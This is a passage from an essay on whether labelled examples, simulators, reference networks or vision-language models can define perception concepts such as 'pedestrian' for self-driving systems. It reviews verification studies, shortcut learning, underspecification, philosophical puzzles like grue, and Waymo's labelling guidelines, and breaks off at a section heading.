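To prove such a statement, engineers must translate the simulator into logic along with the network. *CAMUS* describes a tool for translating networks but leaves simulators to future work. Its demonstration uses black-and-white images in which each obstacle is a single white pixel. The network must output a command to change direction if there is a white pixel in the bottom half of the image. The abstract reports a formal proof for this network, but the paper postpones the results to a later version. A programmer could write this detector in one line, so the example lacks the difficulty that leads people to use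 machine learning.

The verification competition's vehicle-distance problems follow the same plan, but use a learned generator network rather than a hand-written simulator to draw the vehicle. They show that such proofs are possible for small systems, but a realistic street simulator may have thousands or millions of parameters.

The formula is also too strict. If a pedestrian stands entirely behind a van, the parameters include the pedestrian but the image doesn't show one. The same image would result if nobody were there, so no perception component can be right in both cases. Engineers would have to limit the requirement to pedestrians who are visible enough, perhaps those with at least 30 percent of the body in view. A simulator can calculate exactly how much of the body is in view, which is an advantage over photographs, but somebody has to choose the minimum.

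Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated images must be realistic and varied enough. If the simulator draws skin or clothing too simply, a network may learn to recognise the simplification, and engineers could then conclude little about real pedestrians from a proof about simulated ones. Engineers have to compare the images with photographs to find out whether they are realistic, and they have no formal definition of "realistic" either.

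Variety is the harder requirement, because a simulator can only combine things that someone has modelled. The simulator draws pedestrians from a collection of body models, with rules for how they dress and move. If nobody has modelled a wheelchair, no setting of the parameters produces one, and even a complete proof doesn't cover wheelchair users. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that is hard for a person to think of in advance. A simulator with trucks, colours and weather among its parameters can produce this combination even if its designers never thought of it.

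## The view that a trained model can serve as the definition

Some researchers suggest using a second trained network, instead of a simulator, as the reference for the first. The second network can learn from whatever a camera recorded, and unlike a set of labels, it can classify any pixel array. It is also a formal definition in the strict sense, because it is an exact mathematical condition that settles every input. But it is unclear whether a network trained to recognise stop signs defines "stop sign" or only the set of images that this particular network classifies as stop signs.

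### Specification networks

In their stop-sign example, Xie and colleagues consider a driving network *f* that receives a camera image *x* and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. They train another network, *g*, to do nothing except recognise stop signs. They call *g* a specification network, and the requirement becomes

for every *x*, if *g*(*x*) = yes, then *f*(*x*) = decelerate.

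A program can check this because both networks consist of arithmetic. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs *a* and *b* and weights 2 and −1 computes *y* = 2*a* − *b*, then outputs *y* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The program writes such a formula for every neuron in *f* and *g*, with the same image as input to both networks. It then adds the opposite of the requirement, that *g*(*x*) = yes and *f*(*x*) is not "decelerate", and uses a constraint solver to look for numbers that satisfy all of these conditions. If no such numbers exist, the requirement holds for every possible image. Any solution the solver finds includes the pixel values of an image that breaks the requirement. Combining two networks only makes the formula longer, so Xie and colleagues could use an existing verifier, Marabou, without substantial changes to its core.

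A proof of local robustness covers only images close to one photograph, so a proof about all images would be a big improvement. But the experiments were very small. They used ten kinds of German traffic sign and a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested the simpler requirement that *f* must output a certain class whenever *g* recognises it. The solver proved this for every traffic-sign network but for none of the digit networks. It found counterexamples for all the digit networks except one, where it ran out of time after 30 minutes. Xie and colleagues had shrunk the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the problem manageable. *f* had only 36 neurons between input and output, and *g* had 15.

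They suspect the proofs succeeded because the resolution was low. The requirement would also be true, whatever *f* did, if the specification network *g* never gave a positive output, and the proof wouldn't reveal this. Anyone relying on such a proof therefore needs to know how often *g* detects real signs, which takes labelled images.

The stop-sign requirement also doesn't cover images where *g* outputs no, so a car that always brakes satisfies it. Engineers can add a second requirement that *f* must not brake for a sign when *g* detects none, but then *f* has to reproduce all of *g*'s mistakes. *f* must brake for a red advertisement if *g* classifies it as a stop sign, and must not brake for a stop sign behind a branch if *g* misses it.

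Specification networks may be more useful for describing which images make sense, since nobody can do this with a formula. Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce the images it receives. Its error is usually small for images like those in its training data and large for others, so they restricted the solver to images with a small error. With this restriction, the counterexamples for digits looked like digits rather than random noise, which made them more useful to developers.

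Another experiment tested whether two networks trained for the same task always gave nearly the same scores. None of the pairs tested did. The solver could pick meaningless images, so we can't infer much from this about how often such networks disagree on real photographs. But it shows that training for a task doesn't lead to a single function, so whoever chooses *g* is choosing one of many possible definitions.

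Size is also a problem, because the solver has to deal with *g* and *f* together, and a *g* that could recognise signs on real streets would be much larger than 15 neurons. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing requirements in meaningful units and translating them into the numbers a network receives. In its example, a network that keeps a car on the road in a crosswind receives each position *x*, in metres, as (*x* + 4)/8, so a limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. "Stop sign" has no such formula, so *g* would have to take its place. Daggitt and colleagues say their method is not easily applicable to computer vision, because it needs a suitable specification to start from.

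### Reading concepts from a vision-language model

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP, a model trained on many captioned images, instead of training a new network for every concept. CLIP turns each image or piece of text into a vector of 512 numbers, and its training makes the two vectors point in similar directions when the text fits the image. The similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "a photo of a metallic object" can then serve as a measure of how metallic the image looks.

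Their specification language, Con_spec, compares such measures. For example, one can write

*predict*(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

which means that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears". The aim is to check that the classifier is right for the right reasons.

The classifier in their study was ResNet18, which also turns an image into 512 numbers before its last layer picks one of ten classes. These numbers don't mean the same as CLIP's, so the researchers built a map between them. Let *a*(*x*) be ResNet18's list for image *x* and *b*(*x*) CLIP's. They looked for a matrix *M* and a list of constants *d* that minimise the average of

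‖*M* *a*(*x*) + *d* − *b*(*x*)‖²

over about 21,000 training images. On test images, the map accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's numbers.

With this map, a solver can compute both the predicted class and the strength of each concept from ResNet18's 512 numbers. It therefore doesn't need to process the rest of ResNet18 or any of CLIP's image network, and each check takes at most a few seconds.

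To test whether CLIP's concepts match what people mean by them, Mangal and colleagues used a dataset in which people had labelled every photograph for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 percent of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gave 72 comparisons such as wheels > wings. The comparisons, except those involving "text", held for most test images of trucks. This is reasonable evidence that CLIP's concepts are usable, but it comes from labelled photographs.

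The proofs were less successful. The researchers had to specify which lists of 512 numbers the solver should consider, and they started with the full range that each number took across all the images classified as trucks. Those ranges include many combinations that no real image produces, and the requirements often failed there. The requirements held only in small regions, some of which contained just one image.

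The map can also carry over a network's mistakes, because it computes the concepts from the network's own numbers. In one example, CLIP correctly classified a photograph of a ship, while ResNet18 classified it as a frog. When the researchers passed ResNet18's numbers through the map and classified the result in the way CLIP does, they got "frog" again. A classifier that confuses a ship with a frog may therefore pass a check that frogs must have frog-like features. The check shows whether the network's answer fits its internal state, but not whether the answer fits the picture. Mangal and colleagues accept a related limit when they say that their verification is "sound only with respect to" the meaning that the map gives to each concept.

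### Models that take a written class description

With newer models, people could write down where a concept's boundary lies and leave a trained model to connect the words to pixels. Salay and Czarnecki's condition *Ped1* failed because a computer could not evaluate *Leg* on a patch of pixels, but a model that finds legs on request can do so, though imperfectly. If a car maker decided that hoverboard riders are pedestrians, it could add a sentence saying so instead of relabelling 100,000 photographs. This seems the most promising version of the view, provided that the models follow what people write.

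In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta model that takes a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines every matching object in an image or short video. They call this task, promptable concept segmentation, "intrinsically ambiguous". A "mouse" can be an animal or a device, and it is unclear whether a "mirror" includes its frame. For one part of the test set, three people annotated each phrase separately, and the researchers scored the model against the annotation it matched best. SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, more than twice the best earlier system's score. They estimate human performance at 72.8. Accepting any of three answers is a fair way to score ambiguous phrases, but a complete specification would leave only one right answer.

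Users can also correct SAM 3 by drawing a box around an object it missed or wrongly included. In simulations, three such corrections raised the score by 21.6 points, so examples still help a lot even when the model has a description. A later version, SAM 3.1, processes all tracked objects together, which Meta says makes it more efficient and more accurate in crowded scenes, but this doesn't make the phrases any clearer.

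A noun phrase is too short for a definition with exceptions. SAM 3 can handle longer requests with the help of a language model, which reduces them to noun phrases and then filters the results. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAM3-I* that conditions get lost this way. For example, "people pushing a bicycle but not riding one" might become "people". To let SAM 3 accept whole sentences directly, they added small trainable modules and trained them on about 850,000 instructions. But these instructions pick out objects in a particular picture, whereas a labelling guideline sets general rules for a class.

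Vats, Rathee and Davis (2025), in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*, tested models on the self-driving company Waymo's rules for labelling pedestrians. Waymo's own labels sometimes break these rules, so the researchers hand-picked 101 images whose labels follow them strictly. Each model outlined the pedestrians after receiving either the word "pedestrian" alone, a condensed version of the rules, or the full text. The score, gIoU, is the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all images. A perfect match scores 100.

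| Method | One word | Condensed rules | Full rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 66.7 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| Grounded SAM | 75.0 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 69.0 |
| Multi-agent method | – | – | 80.6 |

LISA-13B and Grounded SAM work with short phrases, and they were nearly useless when given the full rules. Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from Google, could handle the long text but gained only about one point from it. Grounded SAM scored higher with the single word "pedestrian" than Gemini did with all the rules. Most pedestrians are probably ordinary enough that a model can find them without any rules, so a high score is weak evidence that a model has followed the rules.

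Vats and colleagues' multi-agent method gives better evidence. One instance of Gemini marks the pedestrians, and an earlier version of SAM draws the outlines. Other instances of Gemini then compare the result with the rules most relevant to the image and propose corrections, for up to four rounds. Selecting the relevant rules and cropping the image raised the score from 69.0 to 73.9, and the rounds of criticism raised it to 80.6.

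Some of the remaining mistakes concern the rules. In one image, the method left out an umbrella a pedestrian was holding because it wrongly applied an exclusion for objects over 2 metres. In another, it corrected one cyclist it had marked as a pedestrian but missed a second. Vats and colleagues add that ambiguous or conflicting guidelines make the method less stable. Their hand-picked images probably contain few cases where the rules are unclear, so the method may do worse on ordinary traffic.

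Two other studies are less encouraging. In *AutoExpert*, Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) tried to label driving data automatically from the guidelines of two public datasets. One dataset counts the rider as part of a "bicycle", while models trained on web data have learned the everyday meaning, which excludes the rider. They used a language model to find better search terms in the guidelines, and further trained a detector on four to eight images per class. These and other changes raised average precision in locating objects in three dimensions from 12.1 to 25.4 out of 100. That is still low, although part of the difficulty is in placing three-dimensional boxes, which is unrelated to definitions.

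Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, gave models written instructions for 100 datasets from fields such as medicine and industry. Qwen2.5-VL did better with the instructions than with class names alone, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did considerably worse. Training a detector further on about ten examples per class worked better than any form of prompting. Robicheaux and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to detect objects only from prompts in a rigid format. In these tests, a few examples conveyed a concept more reliably than a description did, though newer models may well follow instructions better.

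### Whether the question returns one level up

The main objection to all of these proposals is that the reference model also learned from examples. If a dataset cannot replace a specification, it is hard to see how a network trained on a dataset could. Xie and colleagues begin to answer this by proposing that developers train *g* on different data from *f*, preferably with a different architecture. Researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories, and regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks for certification.

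Reuse is a real advantage. Suppose someone has proved that *f* decelerates whenever *g* answers yes. Then *f* can fail to brake for a stop sign only if *g* misses that sign, so

Pr[*f* fails to brake | stop sign] ≤ Pr[*g* misses it | stop sign].

If *g* misses one sign in 10,000, *f* fails on at most one in 10,000. A regulator could test *g* once, with far more labelled images than any single company could afford, and the result would apply to the network of every company that proved the requirement. The limit holds only for the kind of images used in the test. Labels are still necessary, but only to test one network instead of dozens.

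Independent data also matter because *g* can reveal only those errors of *f* that it does not share. If neither network has learned to recognise snow-covered signs, the proof can succeed even though the car drives past them. If *g* has learned to recognise them, the solver can find a snowy sign that *f* misses. The same applies when engineers skip the proof and compare the two networks on unlabelled photographs. Suppose each network misses one sign in 100. If their errors are independent, the comparison exposes 99 percent of the signs that *f* misses. If *g* also misses half of those signs, the comparison exposes only 50 percent.

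In practice, independence is hard to achieve. Most of the common pedestrian datasets lacked wheelchair users, so networks trained on different datasets could easily have the same gap. Errors can also pass from one large model to another. To produce SAM 3's training data, Carion and colleagues trained a language model on people's decisions to accept or reject outlines, then used it to check further outlines automatically. This roughly doubled the speed of labelling, but the checking model's mistakes can end up in SAM 3. The multi-agent method uses the same version of Gemini to mark pedestrians and to criticise the result, which may be one reason why a cyclist got past the check.

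Publishing *g* would help find such errors, since anyone could search for signs it misses. But companies could then tune their networks to agree with *g*, even where it is wrong. If every manufacturer used the same reference, an error in it could appear in all their cars, while separately developed detectors would be more likely to fail in different cases. Everyone would also have to repeat their proofs whenever the regulator corrected *g*.

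A regulator could try to settle the question by defining a pedestrian as whatever *g* detects. This might be acceptable for hoverboard riders, because somebody has to draw the line, though its position would depend on accidents of training rather than anyone's decision. But if *g* missed a person lying in the road, everyone would say that *g* was wrong, and the regulator would correct it. People could say this only because they already have a concept of a pedestrian to judge *g* by, so *g* is a stand-in for the concept and doesn't define it.

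People can read a written description such as "include wheelchair users" and object to it, which they can't do with a model's millions of weights. But the description only affects the car if the model follows it, and to check that, someone has to collect and label pictures of wheelchair users.

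## Whether finitely many examples pick out the intended concept

All four views rely on labelled examples, if only to test a reference model. But a finite set of examples always fits more than one concept. Suppose a network is trained on the first five photographs below and is later given the last two, which are unlabelled.

| Photograph | Label | Rule A: it shows a bird | Rule B: the background is sky |
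|---|---|---|---|
| Gull in flight | yes | yes | yes |
| Swallow in flight | yes | yes | yes |
| Hawk circling | yes | yes | yes |
| Dog on a lawn | no | no | no |
| Car in a garage | no | no | no |
| Hen in a barn | – | yes | no |
| Aeroplane in flight | – | no | yes |

Both rules fit all five labels, but they classify the hen and the aeroplane differently. Whoever labelled the photographs was thinking of birds, but someone thinking of sky would have given the same labels. Testing on held-out photographs doesn't help if the birds in them are flying too. The learning theorem doesn't help either, because it bounds the error only on images like the training images, and both rules classify those correctly.

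Suppose there are *N* possible images and people have labelled *m* of them. A rule gives yes or no for every image, so there are 2^*N* possible rules. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, which leaves 2^(*N* − *m*). Exactly half of these return yes for any given unlabelled image, because each rule that returns yes for it can be paired with one that returns no for it and gives the same answers everywhere else. For example, if each pixel is black or white, there are 16 possible images of two by two pixels, and so 65,536 rules. Labels for ten of the images leave 64 rules, and 32 of these return yes for any one of the other six.

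If all rules for labelling images count equally, the labelled examples carry no information about images outside the dataset. A learner can generalise beyond the examples only by preferring some rules to others, and researchers call these preferences its inductive bias. In *Magical Categories*, an essay on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2008) counts 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, and concludes that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

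### Grue emeralds and pointing at nuts

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are green, an emerald dug up in 2031 will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

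Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are examined before 2030 and blue, or otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to explain "green". Goodman's own solution was that people trust the words they have often used successfully in past predictions. A network trained only on yes-or-no labels has no such history, but a model trained on captioned images may get something similar, since people wrote the captions in their established vocabulary.

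Wittgenstein argues in the *Philosophical Investigations* that when someone teaches a word by pointing, the learner can always take the pointing in different ways. If someone points at two nuts and says that this is called "two", the learner could take "two" to be the name of this particular group of nuts. The teacher can add that "two" is a number, but this helps only a learner who already knows what a number is. Labelling a photograph is a rather imprecise form of pointing, because the label "bird" applies to the whole picture, including the branches and the sky. Drawing a box around the bird narrows this down, but a rule about feathers, beaks or brown blobs might still fit every box.

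### Tanks, smiles and small black dogs

The best-known example in *Magical Categories* is a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

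Yudkowsky had seen several versions of this story but never found an original source, and says it may not be true. The story still shows how a network could pass a test on 100 held-out photographs using entirely the wrong rule, but it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen.

The essay is mainly a reply to Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then use what they learned as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would be very unlikely to miss a distinction that is trivial for people. Yudkowsky thinks the distinction is trivial only for someone who knows what the category is for. If the training data contain smiles, frowns, cats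 and boats, a rule that counts a microscopic smiley face as a smile fits the data as well as one that doesn't. Someone sorting artworks would want the Mona Lisa to count as smiling, even though she is a painting. A braking system should ignore a picture of a person on the side of a bus, but a system that surveys advertisements should count it.

Yudkowsky also argues that some new cases raise considerations that played no part in the original labelling. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether doctors may switch off a patient's life support, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. This seems to be the strongest part of the essay, since even a learner that could work out exactly what the labellers had been thinking would find no opinion about hoverboards if the labellers had never heard of them.

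Armstrong, in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, separates two things that people can learn from examples. In an ostensive definition, someone points at instances and the learner generalises to a natural category. A distinction is a rule that only separates members from non-members in familiar surroundings. If someone has only ever seen small black dogs, and no other small black things, "small and black" is a good distinction. Elsewhere, the ostensive definition should extend to white poodles, whereas the distinction excludes them and includes black rocks. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically learn distinctions, and that this is why they make mistakes in new surroundings.

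Concepts can also depend on the order in which a learner meets new cases. Someone who knows only small black dogs might next meet wolves and Saint Bernards, and accept both as dogs. If they generalise again from this larger group, they may form a category of "dog-wolves". If they had met all the animals at once, they would probably have formed the usual concept. An engineering team's concept could drift in the same way if the team extends its dataset one city at a time and settles each doubtful case by comparing it with the previous version of the dataset.

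Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for carrying a concept sensibly into new situations. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, gives the example of a hot-dog classifier that is given an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. Armstrong's essay assumes that there is usually one natural way to extend a concept but admits that there could be several candidates, and the hot dog may well be such a case.

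### Why learners do not consider every rule

No real learner treats all 2^(2^65,536) rules alike. Almost all of them are patternless lists of answers that no network of practical size could represent. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, name four sources of inductive bias: the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The usual procedure, for example, favours simple functions. Engineers can benefit from these biases without stating the concept.

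Critics of *Magical Categories* point out that its examples have aged badly. Yudkowsky presented training a network on winning and losing games as an obviously hopeless way to make a chess player. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a network trained on board positions. Current language models also correctly answer no when asked whether someone who wanted more smiles had microscopic smiley faces in mind. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that knowing the right answer is different from acting on it. That may be a good defence of the essay's conclusions about AI risk, but the essay also describes the problem as one of communicating a category's boundaries to a machine. On that point the critics seem to be right, at least for familiar cases.

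The smiley-face test is weak evidence about how a model handles unfamiliar cases. People have discussed the example online for years, so a language model has probably seen it in training, along with the answer people prefer. Testing whether a model extends concepts as people do requires cases that nobody has written about.

Children mostly end up agreeing about which animals are dogs, which is evidence that finitely many examples can be enough. According to Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher W. V. Quine thought that people have an innate capacity to judge similarity. If so, people can teach each other a concept by pointing at examples because they tend to generalise in the same way. A network has different tendencies, so whether examples are enough for it depends on how closely these match human ones. Freiesleben reviews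 the evidence and concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use.

A preference for simple rules can also lead away from the intended concept. "The background is sky" is a much simpler rule than "it shows a bird", because a program can often detect sky by checking whether the top of the picture is blue or grey.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People go by shape. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when stars and moons appeared in other positions, so it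 had learned the rule about position.

Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, meaning one that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images from elsewhere. In their account, only some of all possible rules fit the training images, only some of those also fit the test images, and the intended rule is one of these. An ordinary test can eliminate rules that fit only the training images, but it can't separate the intended rule from the shortcuts.

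Image classifiers have behaved similarly. One recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did worse than expected on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible in the scan, and factored in how common pneumonia was there. A third may have told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, an example that Freiesleben repeats.

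These cases show that networks sometimes learn the wrong rule, but not that they usually do, because researchers are more likely to report striking failures. An engineer who knows about a shortcut can often remove it, for example by adding cows on beaches to the dataset. The architecture can help too, since a convolutional network could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons. But both remedies require someone to think of the shortcut. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove that requirement, because large datasets still contain systematic biases. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data "cannot replace making assumptions".

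### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that a training procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but follow different rules. They call such a procedure underspecified. This problem is different from a dataset rewarding the wrong rule, which should make every network trained on it fail in the same way.

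They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the starting parameters. They also took BiT, a larger network that others had trained on 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 separate times. They tested all the networks on severely distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday things in unusual positions and settings. The first five rows of the table give average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

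| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Two networks disagree, ImageNet (same classes as ObjectNet) | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Two networks disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

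The 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the range within two standard deviations of their average accuracy ran from about 15 to 24.5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted which copies would do better on pixelated ones. Since the copies were trained on identical labels, neither the labels nor the engineers' deliberate choices can explain the difference.

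The disagreement figures are less dramatic than they look, because when two networks are right only about a quarter of the time, much of their disagreement consists of different wrong answers. Accuracy on ObjectNet also varied little, though more than chance would explain. BiT's figures suggest that more data and a larger network narrow the range of rules, but the 30 versions of BiT all started from the same pre-trained network, so they would probably resemble each other anyway.

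D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system meant for real use. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Their accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the standard test. Two of the versions had about equally reliable confidence scores for each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A car maker that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem, and a test with the old camera would not reveal it.

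### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a network gets it wrong, often by changing the pixels too slightly for people to see. Geirhos and colleagues interpret these errors at least partly as shortcuts, not just as glitches in a network that has otherwise learned the right concept, because the changes affect patterns that people can't see but that predict the labels very well. On this account, the network has learned a rule that agrees with the human one on ordinary photographs, and the attacker finds pictures for which the two rules give different labels.

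In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest in which a network's mistakes can't be blamed on pictures that people find doubtful. The network receives a picture and must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. At least three people judge each picture, and it counts only if all of them are sure that it contains one of the two and not the other, and that nobody else would disagree. The bird or bicycle also has to be real, completely visible and at least half the size of the picture. These conditions eliminate decoys, half-hidden birds and most other cases that make "bird" hard to define.

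Attackers may use any picture and have full access to the network's code and parameters. One confident mistake defeats the network. It may abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures, but on a set of ordinary pictures it may abstain at most 20 percent of the time and must get the rest right. The organisers promised a large prize for the first network to go undefeated for 90 days.

The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* began with a warm-up, in which networks faced a few fixed attacks. On the scoreboard, a ResNet trained on ImageNet scores 100 percent on ordinary pictures, counting only the 80 percent on which it is most confident. Its score drops to 1.6 and 4.0 percent under two attacks that make small changes to pixels. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100 percent on every warm-up test.

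That was an advance, but a network can withstand fixed attacks without having learned anything more about birds. Brown and colleagues describe a trick that stops both pixel attacks by adding random noise and rounding the network's scores to 0 or 1. Only the full contest would have tested whether a network agrees with people on every clear picture. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a dated copy of the project's page, the organisers were still checking the winning entry and preparing the contest in April 2020, and the code last changed that September.

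### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used networks trained to sort photographs into fixed classes. Current models learn from far more images and also from text. They would probably recognise a cow on a beach, but they fail in different ways.

*Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) reported that leading models could not read text hidden in a landscape, letters in a colour-blindness chart or distorted three-dimensional characters, all of which people recognise immediately. Giving the models more attempts didn't help, which suggests they lacked the ability altogether.

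A year later, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent, both at their highest effort settings. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, includes only visual questions that people could solve, 2,876 in total. The best of eight models answered 65.6 percent correctly within three attempts.

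In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) found much higher scores on everyday questions. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and these five models' average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across variants and repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

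Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Each family also started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions. Given several tries, the top five models succeeded on every family, so they evidently had the abilities they needed but didn't apply them every time.

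These results give little support to the worry that finitely many examples underdetermine a concept, because a model that miscounts steaming mugs may still have the right concept of a mug. Even so, an occasional failure to detect something obvious is a serious problem in a self-driving car. The results also do not show that the worry is outdated, since none of these benchmarks systematically separates a concept from the cues that usually accompany it.

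### An experiment that would decide

The experiments of 2018 to 2020 support the critics of training sets. The most direct evidence comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who found that networks trained on identical labels learned different rules. Those who trust examples can point to recent models' high scores on everyday questions, since a model could hardly score so well if its concepts often differed from human ones. But the two sets of results concern different models and tasks.

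Researchers could test the same models on both. They could start with a training set like the table of birds, in which every bird is in the sky and nothing else is, and train several dozen networks on it with different seeds, some from scratch and some already trained on captioned images. They would then test the networks on pictures of hens in barns and aeroplanes in flight, keeping only pictures on which every human judge agreed, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest. If nearly all the networks answered as people do, their built-in preferences would have made up for what the labels left open. If nearly all of them labelled the aeroplanes as birds and the hens as not birds, the networks would share a preference that people lack. If they split, the outcome would depend on chance. Average accuracy can't reliably distinguish the last two cases, so the researchers would also have to measure how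 often pairs of networks agree.

A network trained on captions has already been trained on uses of the word "bird", so the new labels might contribute little to its success. Researchers could avoid this problem by using invented categories, as Rosch and Mervis did with people in 1975. This would let them test how many examples a network needs before it applies a new category to new cases as people do.

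This experiment can test only rival rules that somebody has thought of. To look for others, researchers would have to run the full bird-or-bicycle contest on current models, with attackers free to submit any picture that people find clear. If determined attackers failed for months, that would be good evidence that the network's rule matches the human one wherever people agree, but it would provide no evidence about pictures on which the judges disagree.

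## Whether labels record a settled concept

The bird-or-bicycle contest discards every picture on which the judges disagree. People who build driving datasets can't do that, because a street scene contains whoever happened to be there, and someone has to decide whether a man on a skateboard is a pedestrian. They decide many such cases in advance in the labelling guideline they give annotators. The concept a network learns therefore depends partly on who wrote the guideline and for what purpose.

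### Waymo's rules for pedestrians

Vats and colleagues condensed Waymo's guideline for their experiments. In their version, annotators do not mark mannequins, statues, dummies, covered objects, billboards, posters, reflections or people indoors as pedestrians. They do mark people on skateboards, but people riding bicycles belong to a separate class, "cyclist". An umbrella, handbag or sign that goes with a person counts as part of the pedestrian if it is under 2 metres, and so does a small child. Larger objects don't count, and neither does anything the person is pushing, such as a bicycle or a shopping cart.

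Some of these rules only guard against mistakes. A mannequin is not a person, so an annotator who marks one as a pedestrian makes a factual error, regardless of the guideline. Mannequins were also a counterexample to the anatomical condition *Ped1*, but a guideline can exclude them with a single word because annotators already know what a mannequin is.

Other rules are decisions. A woman behind a café window is a person, but Waymo presumably leaves her out because she can't step in front of the car from there. Skateboarders and cyclists both travel on wheels, and the meaning of "pedestrian" doesn't explain why skateboarders are grouped with people on foot while cyclists get a separate class. A sign 1.9 metres long isn't part of the person holding it, but it makes sense to include it in the label because a car should keep clear of both. A man carrying a toddler seems to count as one pedestrian,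 which probably does no harm in a braking system but would give the wrong number to anyone using the labels to count people.

Some of Waymo's labels break these rules. Vats and colleagues show a street scene at two moments, and the outlines follow the rule about small items in the first but break it in the second. According to Waymo's dataset page, *Perception*, annotators who label camera images pixel by pixel choose from 28 classes, including "Pedestrian Object", so some who left a handbag out of the pedestrian may have been following a different rule. But that wouldn't explain why the same scene is labelled differently a moment later. At least one of the two labels must be wrong, and we can tell which only by checking the guideline.

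### The same person under different guidelines

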